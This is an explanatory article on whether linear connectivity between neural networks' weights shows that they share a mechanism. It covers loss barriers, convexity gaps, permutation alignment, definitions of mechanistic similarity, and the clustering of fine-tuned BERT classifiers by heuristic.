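# Does linear connectivity in weight space show that two neural networks work the same way?

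## What does it mean for two networks to be linearly connected?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture's pixel values, multiplies them by weights and adds them up in a series of layers, and outputs a score for each possible label. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on a small batch of examples, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Two runs on the same data end with different weights if they start from different random weights or process the batches in a different order.

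Two networks can score almost equally on ordinary test examples and still follow different rules. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some relied mostly on whether the two sentences shared words, while others were sensitive to syntax. To test two trained networks for linear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a solution that training arrives at), researchers mix their weights in varying proportions and check whether the mixtures still perform well. Several groups have since used the result as evidence about whether two networks work in the same way.

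### Interpolation and the barrier

A network with a million weights corresponds to a point in a space of a million dimensions, and the loss gives every point a height, so researchers speak of a loss landscape. Take two networks of the same architecture with weights θA and θB. Linear interpolation produces the networks on the straight line between them:

θ(α) = αθA + (1−α)θB, with α running from 0 to 1.

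If a weight is 0.8 in network A and 0.2 in network B, it is 0.5 in the mixture at α = 0.5 and 0.35 in the mixture at α = 0.25. The same rule applies to every weight. One then measures the mixture's loss without further training.

Averaging two networks' weights differs from ensembling, which averages their outputs. The common loss functions are convex in the outputs, so an ensemble's loss never exceeds the average of the two networks' losses. Averaged weights have no such guarantee, because the layers multiply weights together and a mixture of two good sets can compute something unrelated to either. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, test error reached 90%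 at the midpoint of the line between the two networks' weights, the same as random guessing.

The barrier puts a number on this failure. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it as the largest excess of the mixture's loss L over the same mixture of the two endpoint losses:

B(θA, θB) = max over α of { L(αθA + (1−α)θB) − [αL(θA) + (1−α)L(θB)] }.

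The excess is zero at both endpoints, so the barrier cannot be negative. Two networks are linearly connected when it is near zero.

An older convention subtracts the plain mean of the two endpoint values. It comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), which defined the linear form of connectivity and studied it at scale. The two conventions agree when the endpoints perform equally well. If instead the loss climbs steadily from 0.2 at A to 0.6 at B, the plain mean is 0.4 and the highest point is 0.6, so the older formula gives a barrier of 0.2 although the loss has no peak between A and B. The weighted formula gives zero. Both remain in use. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) uses the weighted form, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain mean. "Barrier" below means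 the weighted form unless a study used the plain mean.

Researchers also choose which quantity to plot and how small a barrier counts as "near zero". Frankle and colleagues measured error, the share of examples that the network labels wrongly, at 30 evenly spaced values of α, and called networks connected if the barrier stayed under 2%. Entezari and colleagues measured training loss, mostly at the midpoint, after finding that the midpoint value differed from the true maximum by less than 0.0001. A mixture may pick the right labels with less confidence than the two original networks, which raises the loss but not the error. Ito and colleagues found this in very wide networks and rescaled the mixture's outputs by a constant before computing the loss. The loss barrier approached zero only with that correction.

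### The convexity gap

A zero barrier does not rule out a hill on the line. Consider losses at five equally spaced points between two networks:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Excess over the mixed endpoint losses | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

Both endpoints have a loss of 1.0, so the baseline is 1.0 all along the line. No mixture exceeds it, so the barrier is 0. Yet the line crosses two valleys with a ridge between them. From α = 0.25 to α = 0.75, the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and then falls again.

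Juneja and colleagues introduced the convexity gap to catch this case. It is the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line:

CG(θA, θB) = max over γ and β of B(γθA + (1−γ)θB, βθA + (1−β)θB),

where γ and β, both between 0 and 1, pick the two ends of the sub-segment. In the example the worst sub-segment runs from α = 0.25 to α = 0.75. Its endpoints both have a loss of 0.4 and its middle has 0.8, so the convexity gap is 0.4. The whole line is one of its own sub-segments, which means that the gap is never smaller than the barrier. It is zero only if the loss is convex along the line, that is, if no stretch of the curve bulges above the chord joining its ends.

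Dips of this kind do occur between trained networks. Juneja and colleagues found that the ordinary test loss fell noticeably between the endpoints when both were sentence classifiers that did not rely on word overlap. If the loss falls along the path, a later rise may stay below the endpoint level, and the barrier will not measure it.

The convexity gap leads to a definition of a basin. For a tolerance ε, Juneja and colleagues call a convex region an ε-convex basin if, for any points w₁, …, wₙ in it and any non-negative proportions α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1,

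L(Σ αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + Σ αₖL(wₖ).

With only two points, this inequality means that the barrier between them is at most ε. It holds for every pair in the region, sub-segments included, so the convexity gap inside an ε-convex basin is at most ε. The converse fails because three networks can be linearly connected pair by pair while the loss rises in the middle of the triangle they span. Juneja and colleagues saw small central humps of this sort even in planes through three classifiers of the same type. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), a study of networks that share a pre-trained starting point, also requires the loss to increase as one leaves the basin.

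Most experiments check only pairs of networks, so *basin* here means, more loosely, a set of trained networks that are all linearly connected to one another. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that researchers widely read linear connectivity as a sign that two solutions share a basin. This interprets a one-dimensional measurement, and the triangle shows how the interpretation can go too far.

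### The same network with its units in a different order

High loss on the line need not mean that the two networks compute different things. A hidden unit is one of the intermediate numbers in a layer, and the order in which a program lists the units of a layer is arbitrary. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its weight and applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero. The output adds up the two results after multiplying each by an output weight. Let the hidden weights be (1, −1) and the output weights (1, −1). The network computes

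f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

Now swap the two units. The hidden weights become (−1, 1), the output weights become (−1, 1), and the function is still f(x) = x. As points in weight space, however, the two networks lie on opposite sides of the origin. A mixture with share α of the first has hidden weights (2α−1, 1−2α) and output weights (2α−1, 1−2α). Writing s for 2α−1, its output is

f(x) = s·relu(sx) − s·relu(−sx) = s²x = (2α−1)²x.

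At α = 0.75 the output is a quarter of x. At the midpoint every weight is zero, so the output is zero too. Suppose the task is to reproduce x, with squared loss averaged over the two examples x = 1 and x = −1. Both endpoints have zero loss and the midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier between the two networks is 1 even though they contain the same two units. If we swap the units of the second network back, both networks are at the same point in weight space and the barrier disappears.

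The same holds for any layer of any size. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the rule with a permutation matrix P, which reorders the layer's units. If a layer's weights W and offsets b are replaced by PW and Pb, and the next layer's weights W′ by W′Pᵀ, the network's outputs stay the same for every input. They count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units each, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The random seed alone determines which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches.

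Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in the order of units account for most barriers, and that for wide enough networks, nearly all solutions found by SGD fall into one basin once their units are in matching order. Testing this requires a way to find the right order without trying every one, because there are too many. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed two main objectives for permutation alignment.

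Weight matching looks for the reordering π that brings the second network's weights as close as possible to the first's:

minimise over π: ‖θA − π(θB)‖².

Reordering does not change the length of a weight vector, so minimising the distance between θA and π(θB) is the same as maximising their dot product. In the two-unit example the squared distance is 16 before the swap and 0 after it. The method needs no data. Finding the best order is NP-hard with more than two layers, since each layer's order affects its neighbours, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time with the others held fixed and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes, but it may miss the best order.

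Activation matching compares what the units do on actual inputs. Run the same examples through both networks, record each hidden unit's output on each example in a matrix H for every layer, and solve for each layer

minimise over P: ‖H_A − P·H_B‖².

On the inputs x = 1 and x = −1, the first unit of one small network outputs 1 and 0, while the first unit of the other outputs 0 and 1. The total mismatch over both units is 4, and swapping the two units in one network reduces it to 0. Matching units by their outputs makes each layer a separate assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried learning the permutation by directly lowering the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. This gave the lowest barriers but took much more computation.

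With weight matching they reached a zero barrier between two independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, but only after making the layers 32 times wider than standard. In narrower networks, alignment often leaves a barrier. Kiss and colleagues call a pair "aligned" if one network has been permuted this way and "naïve" otherwise. They also found that the accuracy curve between aligned networks has more than one bend. In residual networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, and accuracy then fell towards the middle. The same step between naïve pairs lowered it by 0.07 points. These effects, averaged over 50 pairs, are tiny, but they are another reason to examine the whole line.

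### Spawning

Researchers also obtain linearly connected networks without any permutation, by training them from a shared starting point. In spawning, they train one network for k steps, copy it, and finish training the two copies separately, with different batch orders and random alterations of the training images. Frankle and colleagues devised the procedure to find out when in training the random order of the data stops affecting which region the network ends up in. At k = 0 the copies share only their random starting weights, but copies made early in training already tend to finish linearly connected. For example, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, split ResNet-20 and VGG-16 after five epochs, or five passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. Fine-tuning several copies of one pre-trained language model, as in the sentence-classifier experiments,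 has the same structure with a much longer shared phase.

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) say that linear connectivity commonly appears in two settings, spawning and alignment. Ito and colleagues propose a third, extreme width. They averaged independently trained residual networks of 32 times the usual width without any reordering, and accuracy at the midpoint was 2.7 points below that of the originals, compared with 5.1 points when they first applied weight matching. Results varied widely between runs. A drop of 2.7 points would fail the 2% test of Frankle and colleagues, so whether such a pair counts as linearly connected depends on the threshold.

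### Curved paths

If the path between two networks may bend rather than run straight, almost any two solutions can be connected with low loss. Garipov and colleagues connected two independently trained networks by a path through a third point in weight space, the bend. They trained the bend by repeatedly picking a random position on the path, computing the loss there, and moving the bend to lower it. One bend was enough to keep training loss and test error nearly constant along the path, for the same kinds of network whose error reached 66% to 90% along the straight line. The bend was not unique, since two separate searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks ended with bends 29.6 units apart, when the networks were 50 apart. Yao and colleagues later built winding low-loss paths, by repeated small moves and retraining, for an image generator and for a model that matches pictures with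 captions.

The one-bend path also shows that two networks can each be linearly connected to a third without being linearly connected to each other. The network at the bend has a low-loss straight line to each endpoint, but the straight line between the endpoints crosses a high barrier. The definition of a basin must therefore require every pair of networks in it to be linearly connected, because a chain of connections is not enough.

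Curved low-loss paths are so easy to find that we learn little about a particular pair of networks by finding one between them, so *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* considers only straight lines. The function can also change along a path while the loss stays steady. Using a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, Garipov and colleagues averaged the outputs of one endpoint with those of a network at successive points along the curve. From about 40% of the way along, this average was as accurate as an ensemble of the two independently trained endpoints. Averaging would not have improved accuracy if the networks had made the same mistakes.

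## What counts as two networks using the same mechanism?

Researchers who link linear connectivity to a shared mechanism don't all mean the same thing by "mechanism". For example, if every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, a network can learn to label the animal by its shape or by the background. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) uses the same contrast as its guiding example. Let S be a network that relies on shape and B one that relies on background. There are at least five ways to compare S and B, and whether they count as using the same mechanism depends on the comparison.

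### Five grades of sameness

The weakest grade is equal accuracy. Suppose S and B are tested on 100 new photographs, all of cows on grass or camels on sand, and each labels 95 correctly. They may fail on the same five photographs, or on five different ones each, in which case they disagree on ten. Most studies of linear connectivity show only equal accuracy, because they compare networks that reached a similar loss on the same task.

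Equal predictions on in-distribution data is a stricter test, which counts how often the two networks label the same photograph differently. S and B can still pass it perfectly, since shape and background always point to the same label in these photographs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy. Out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify the differences between networks.

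S and B do not meet the standard of equal response to changed inputs. Given an image of a cow on sand, S outputs "cow" and B outputs "camel". Lubana and colleagues measure this grade of sameness with altered images, and Juneja and colleagues use sentence pairs built to violate a heuristic.

The next grade is matching internal features. Feeding N photographs to both networks and recording the outputs of the D units in one layer gives a table of N rows and D columns for each network. The columns will rarely line up, so one has to decide which differences to ignore. The order of the columns is an obvious one. Some measures also ignore rotations, and others any invertible linear transformation of the features. The choice can decide the result. If the layer has more units than there are photographs, an invertible linear transformation can turn any full-rank table into any other, so a measure that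 ignores such transformations will score S and B as identical whenever their tables have full rank, whatever the networks compute.

According to Klabunde and colleagues, networks with different outputs must have different features at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. S and B may be such an exception, because both could compute shape and background in their earlier layers, while the last layer of S uses only the shape and the last layer of B only the background. Their features would then match, even though the two networks respond differently to a cow on sand. Networks with similar outputs may also have quite dissimilar features.

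Model stitching compares two networks' features by joining the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a small trained connecting layer, then checking whether the hybrid still performs well. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that the standard method is prone to shortcuts, because the hybrid can exploit a cue that neither original network saw in training. It also reports that a modified version could distinguish networks that relied on different cues. Zhou and colleagues instead compare the features of an interpolated network with a blend of the two original networks' features.

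By the strictest standard, two networks use the same mechanism only if they share the same circuit or algorithm. The circuit framework, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, models a behaviour as a graph of components and their causal effects on one another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network's graph of units and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. An explanation also needs a mapping from the activations in the circuit to the variables of an algorithm.

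One way to test such an explanation is to swap internal values between two runs of the network, a procedure that *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out within a framework called causal abstraction. Suppose we think one unit in S holds the animal's shape. We run S on a "base" photograph of a cow on sand and a "source" photograph of a camel on sand. We then repeat the base run, but replace that unit's value with its value from the source run. If S stores the shape in that unit and uses it to name the animal, the output should change from "cow" to "camel". The measure of how well the network and the algorithm correspond is the share of such swaps in which their outputs match.

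Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks run the same algorithm without first writing the algorithm down. They make variants of a network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour, so the variants should run the same algorithm as the original. They then check whether the network's features are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks run the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

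They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hard-coded six methods, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not have distinguished the methods. Scores were high between networks that used the same method, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier circuit analyses. Those analyses also found that larger models needed more components to carry out the same algorithm, so two networks can use the same algorithm without having the same circuit.

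More than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also started from candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network. They tried only two and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different places. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one. A claim that two networks share a circuit therefore depends on the rule for choosing one circuit out of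 many. These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem is as severe in large language models.

### A formal definition based on changed inputs

Lubana and colleagues base a definition on the comparison of responses. They assume that each example comes from a list of hidden attributes z = (z₁, …, zₘ), which a generating process G turns into an input x and a label y. In the cow task, z₁ could be the shape and z₂ the background. They also assume that the attributes vary independently and can be recovered from the input.

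A unit intervention Aᵢ sets the single attribute zᵢ to a chosen value α. To apply it to a photograph, one recovers the attributes, changes one and generates the photograph again:

E(x; Aᵢ) = G_X(Aᵢ(G_X⁻¹(x))),

where G_X is the part of G that produces the input. The label stays as it was. Applied to a cow on grass, an intervention that sets the background to sand gives the same cow on sand, still with the label "cow".

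A network with weights θ is invariant to the intervention if the intervention does not change its average loss on the dataset D:

L(D; θ) = average over α of L(E(D; Aᵢ with value α); θ).

Write I(θ) for the set of interventions to which the network is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

Here are made-up error rates for four networks, using error in place of loss. Networks P and Q mix the two strategies. P relies on shape for 98% of photographs and on background for the rest, and Q does the reverse.

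| Network | Ordinary photographs | Backgrounds randomised | Shapes randomised | Invariant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5% | 5% | 50% | background |
| B | 5% | 50% | 5% | shape |
| P | 5% | 6% | 49% | neither |
| Q | 5% | 49% | 6% | neither |

S and B have different invariance sets, so they are mechanistically dissimilar, as one would want.

Lubana and colleagues also define mechanistic connectivity, which extends the idea to a path between two networks. For each intervention, they make a counterfactual dataset by changing the attribute it targets in every example. Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path if, on every counterfactual dataset, both have low loss and the loss along the path has no barrier.

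Requiring low loss at both ends is awkward because S has 50% error when shapes are random. If shape is on the list of interventions, even two identical copies of S fail the definition. Lubana and colleagues' explanation is looser and requires only that the loss on these datasets not rise along the path. This looser reading works only if the loss has to stay flat, which the usual barrier doesn't require. Between S and B, for example, the error on photographs with random backgrounds might rise evenly from 5% to 50%. The weighted baseline would rise with it, so there would be no barrier, even though the network's reliance on the background would change completely.

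### Where the definition breaks down

In the table, P is almost the same as S, but the definition separates them because a rise of one percentage point is enough to take "background" out of P's invariance set. The definition also counts P and Q as similar, even though they rely on opposite attributes, because neither is invariant to anything. In practice, researchers allow a tolerance for small changes, so whether borderline networks count as similar depends on the tolerance. Reporting how much the loss rises under each intervention is usually more informative than sorting networks into invariant and not invariant.

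Whether two networks count as mechanistically similar also depends on which interventions are included. If the only intervention is changing the background, a network that relies on shape and one that relies on fur texture count as similar. The counterfactual datasets in Lubana and colleagues' experiments vary an artificial cue and the natural image beneath it, so the experiments would not detect that two networks use different natural attributes.

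Comparing average loss also hides some changes. Suppose new backgrounds turn 20 correct answers into errors and 20 errors into correct answers. The error rate stays the same, so the network counts as invariant, although 40 of its predictions changed.

Defining invariance by average loss also undermines a proposition that Lubana and colleagues use to justify testing one attribute at a time, which says that a network invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together. The proof assumes that an intervention leaves the output unchanged on every input, including inputs that another intervention has already altered, but the definition requires only that the average loss on D stay the same. Suppose a network V takes a majority vote of shape, coat colour and background, in a dataset where all three always agree with the label. If we randomise any one of them, the other two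 outvote it and the error stays at zero, so V is invariant to each of the three interventions, as if it used none of these attributes. If we randomise two at once, each is wrong half the time, both are wrong a quarter of the time, and the error rises to 25%.

This example depends on attributes that are correlated in training, which the formal assumption of independent attributes rules out. But a spurious cue requires such a correlation, and Lubana and colleagues create theirs by tying the cue's value to the label. Independence can then only mean that the experimenter can change the attributes separately, in which case one also has to test combinations.

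Finally, a definition based on inputs and losses cannot distinguish two algorithms that give the same answers. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks solve the same problem in different ways. Their internal features differ, but where both networks are correct, no change to the list of numbers will make their losses differ. This may not matter for predicting how a classifier will behave when cows appear on sand, the kind of problem the definition was built for. It matters more for a claim that linear connectivity shows what happens inside a network.

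### Necessary and sufficient

The link between connectivity and mechanism can run in two directions. A low barrier is *necessary* for a shared mechanism if every pair of networks that share a mechanism has a low barrier. It is *sufficient* if every pair with a low barrier shares a mechanism. Each claim has its own counterexample:

| | Low barrier | High barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | consistent with both claims | refutes "necessary" |
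| Different mechanisms | refutes "sufficient" | consistent with both claims |

Someone who finds a low barrier between S and an untested network, and concludes that the new network also relies on shape, is assuming that a low barrier is sufficient for a shared mechanism. Showing that high barriers always come with different mechanisms would not support that conclusion, because it would only establish that a low barrier is necessary.

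Lubana and colleagues conjecture that linear connectivity is necessary for two networks to be mechanistically similar. That is, if two networks cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of units, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. The theorem they offer in support, for a network with one hidden layer, shows that networks relying on attributes of different complexity cannot be linearly connected. This is a restricted form of the claim that connectivity is sufficient for mechanistic similarity, and it does not establish the conjecture. They also accept that networks with different mechanisms can in principle be linearly connected, which would refute the general sufficiency claim.

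It is easier to refute the claim that linear connectivity is sufficient for a shared mechanism than the claim that it is necessary. One linearly connected pair refutes sufficiency if the two networks respond differently to a changed input, such as a cow on sand. Refuting necessity requires showing that two networks share a mechanism, which is contestable, as the earlier discussion of circuits and invariances shows. It also requires showing that no reordering of units removes the barrier between them. Practical alignment methods may miss the best order, so a barrier that remains after alignment is only suggestive evidence.

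For either test to be informative, the barrier and the mechanism should be measured separately. The interesting claim is that a barrier on ordinary photographs predicts how networks respond to counterfactual ones. Measuring the barrier on the counterfactual photographs themselves partly builds a connection with mechanism into the result.

Under a stricter grade of sameness, fewer pairs of networks count as sharing a mechanism, so necessity becomes easier to defend and sufficiency harder. If equal accuracy is enough for sameness, necessity fails for unaligned networks. Garipov and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks from different starts, and both performed well, but the network halfway between them in weight space did no better than guessing. If sameness means using the same algorithm, the result depends on how finely we describe the algorithm. Networks trained on modular addition (addition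 that wraps around like the hours on a clock) can use the same general method with different internal frequencies. If that counts as one mechanism, a high barrier between two such networks is evidence against necessity. If each set of frequencies counts as its own mechanism, we would expect the barrier if sufficiency holds, and it has no bearing on necessity.

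## Do fine-tuned text classifiers with different heuristics lie in separate basins?

Juneja and colleagues compared many copies of one pre-trained language model, all fine-tuned on the same text classification task. They measured the barriers between copies on ordinary validation examples and used separate sets of difficult sentences to test which copies relied on a heuristic. Copies that behaved alike on the difficult sentences tended to be linearly connected, while copies that behaved differently often had a barrier between them. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* had given little reason to expect barriers, since it found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model were linearly connected.

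The language model was BERT, which Google had pre-trained on a large body of English text. Researchers fine-tune BERT into a classifier by adding a small output layer with random weights, called the head, and training the whole network on labelled examples. The copies differed only in their random seed, which in most of the experiments set the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

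### Sentences that break a heuristic

One of the tasks was natural language inference, in which the network decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The training set, MNLI, labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, a network can usually get the label right by answering "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a network could keep the rule and handle those with an extra one about negation.

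They built a test set called HANS around this lexical overlap heuristic and two special cases of it:

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
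| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

For each heuristic, HANS has 5,000 sentence pairs on which the heuristic gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one. Below, "HANS lexical-overlap accuracy" means accuracy on the pairs where the lexical-overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. A network that always follows the heuristic scores 0% on these pairs, and random guessing scores about 50%.

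The 100 MNLI classifiers came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). Their accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On the HANS lexical-overlap cases, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these, where the subject and object swap places ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), it ranged from 0% to 66%. The 100 networks therefore have nearly equal accuracy and make similar predictions on in-distribution data, but they respond very differently to changed inputs.

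For the paraphrase task, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 more copies of BERT on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, labeled by whether they mean the same thing. Pairs with the same words in a different order are rare in QQP, and 80% of them are paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built pairs where word order matters, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" A program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, a language model screened out versions that sounded unnatural, and human raters judged whether the meaning had survived. A BERT classifier trained on QQP was over 90% accurate on QQP but 33% accurate on PAWS-QQP, the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. PAWS-QQP has only 677 evaluation pairs.

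The last task, CoLA, is to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones, such as "Betsy buttered the toast" from "Betsy buttered at the toast". The sentences come from linguistics papers. The out-of-distribution set draws on different papers, so it contains kinds of error absent from the training data. It measures general ability rather than any one heuristic. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 copies of the network for this task.

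### From pairs of networks to clusters

Juneja and colleagues began with the five MNLI networks that did best on HANS lexical overlap and the five that did worst, and interpolated between every pair in steps of 0.1. Between two good networks, or two bad ones, the ordinary MNLI loss did not rise above the endpoints. Most lines from a good network to a bad one crossed a loss barrier, where accuracy on ordinary examples also fell. This may be why averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks has worked well for images but less well for text.

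Choosing only the extremes exaggerates any split, so they then repeated the measurement on all 4,950 pairs of the 100 networks. For each pair, they computed the loss of the 11 networks on the line, endpoints included, on the same 512 randomly chosen validation examples, and calculated the convexity gap from these losses. They treated the gap as a distance between the two networks and applied spectral clustering, which places items with small distances between them close together and then divides them into groups. They did not use HANS or PAWS in the clustering. When they halved the sample to 256 examples, no MNLI network changed cluster.

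The table gives each cluster's average score, with the standard deviation in brackets. F1, used for the paraphrase task, combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases that the network finds. MCC, used for CoLA, measures the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task and test data | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
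|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | accuracy | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) |
| MNLI, HANS lexical overlap | accuracy | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
| QQP, ordinary examples | F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP, PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA, ordinary examples | MCC | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one network) |
| CoLA, sentences from other papers | MCC | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one network) |

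The MNLI result is the strongest. The smaller cluster has 12 networks, and the best of them scores about 16% on HANS, 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average of 30%. Juneja and colleagues call the networks in the larger cluster "generalizing", but the term is relative, because 30% is still well below the 50% expected from guessing. The larger cluster's scores also vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Some of its networks get about half of these cases right, and others get fewer than a fifth. Juneja and colleagues note that its members nearest the boundary behave somewhat more like the heuristic networks. So a network's HANS score is much easier to predict if it is in the smaller basin.

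On QQP the clusters differ by only 0.012 in PAWS F1, a net difference of at most about 30 answers on the 677 test pairs. The higher score also may not mean less reliance on word overlap, the heuristic PAWS was built to test. About 31% of all the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases. If the share is the same in the test pairs, a network that called every pair a paraphrase would get an F1 of about 0.48, which is better than either cluster. The QQP networks do form clusters, but the PAWS scores are weak evidence that the clusters differ in how much they rely on word overlap.

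On CoLA, one network out of 48 accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps. It also had the highest score on the out-of-distribution sentences, 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the rest. That score is not very unusual for the best of 48. If scores followed a bell curve, at least one network would do that well in roughly one experiment out of five. It is more informative that the best scorer was also the one disconnected network. If barriers and scores were unrelated, the chance of that would be 1 in 48, or 1 in 24 if the worst scorer would have counted too. Juneja and colleagues had also chosen a training program for CoLA that produced larger barriers than the one they used elsewhere, and with that program only the order of the data varied between runs. They accept that chance probably decides whether a second cluster appears in a batch of this size.

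### Why "syntax-aware" and "bag of words"?

Juneja and colleagues describe the larger MNLI cluster as syntax-aware and the small one as bag-of-words, meaning that its models consider which words appear in a sentence but ignore their order. The small cluster's low lexical-overlap scores fit this description, because a model that ignores word order cannot tell "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

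For the other half of the description, they rely on the constituent cases of HANS. Networks that did better on these cases tended to fall in the small cluster and to do worse on ordinary MNLI examples. They argue that a network can only apply the constituent heuristic if it can recognise grammatical units. On this account, networks in the larger cluster would fail the constituent cases because they have learned some syntax and use it crudely, while those in the smaller cluster would avoid the mistake because they have learned none. They also considered whether the clusters differed in awareness of word position rather than syntax, but rejected this because the clusters were less clear when they sorted the networks by accuracy on the subsequence cases.

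This explanation is incomplete because the constituent heuristic is a special case of lexical overlap. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", every word of "The artist slept" appears in the premise, so a pure bag-of-words rule gives the wrong answer here too. The small cluster must be doing something more than counting shared words. One possibility is that its networks respond to words like "if", which signal non-entailment without any need for grammar. McCoy and colleagues allow for something similar in the HANS paper, where they note that a model might adopt the general rule and make exceptions for some special cases. Networks may also differ in how readily they answer "entailment". For every HANS heuristic, networks that did better on the cases where the rule fails did worse on the cases where it works. The two clusters make different errors on changed inputs, and "syntax-aware" and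 "bag of words" are a plausible summary of those errors, but nobody has identified the algorithm in either cluster.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 MNLI networks on HANS lexical overlap and stitched them together in pairs, without the usual trained connecting layer. Joining two networks from the same group barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. The same was true for networks from different groups if the join was early, but accuracy dropped significantly when more than three-quarters of the layers came from the network that supplied the early ones. A statistical comparison of the features at each layer showed the same pattern. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the networks build similar features at first and settle on a heuristic only in their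 final layers. Their study shows that the two groups differ in their internal features as well as their behaviour, but it is not an independent replication, because it uses the same networks and only those at the extremes.

### Are the small-cluster networks simply worse?

Networks that do well on ordinary data often do well on unusual data too. The clusters might therefore separate better networks from slightly worse ones, which would also explain the difference in HANS scores. Juneja and colleagues discuss this objection at length, and their results on it are mixed.

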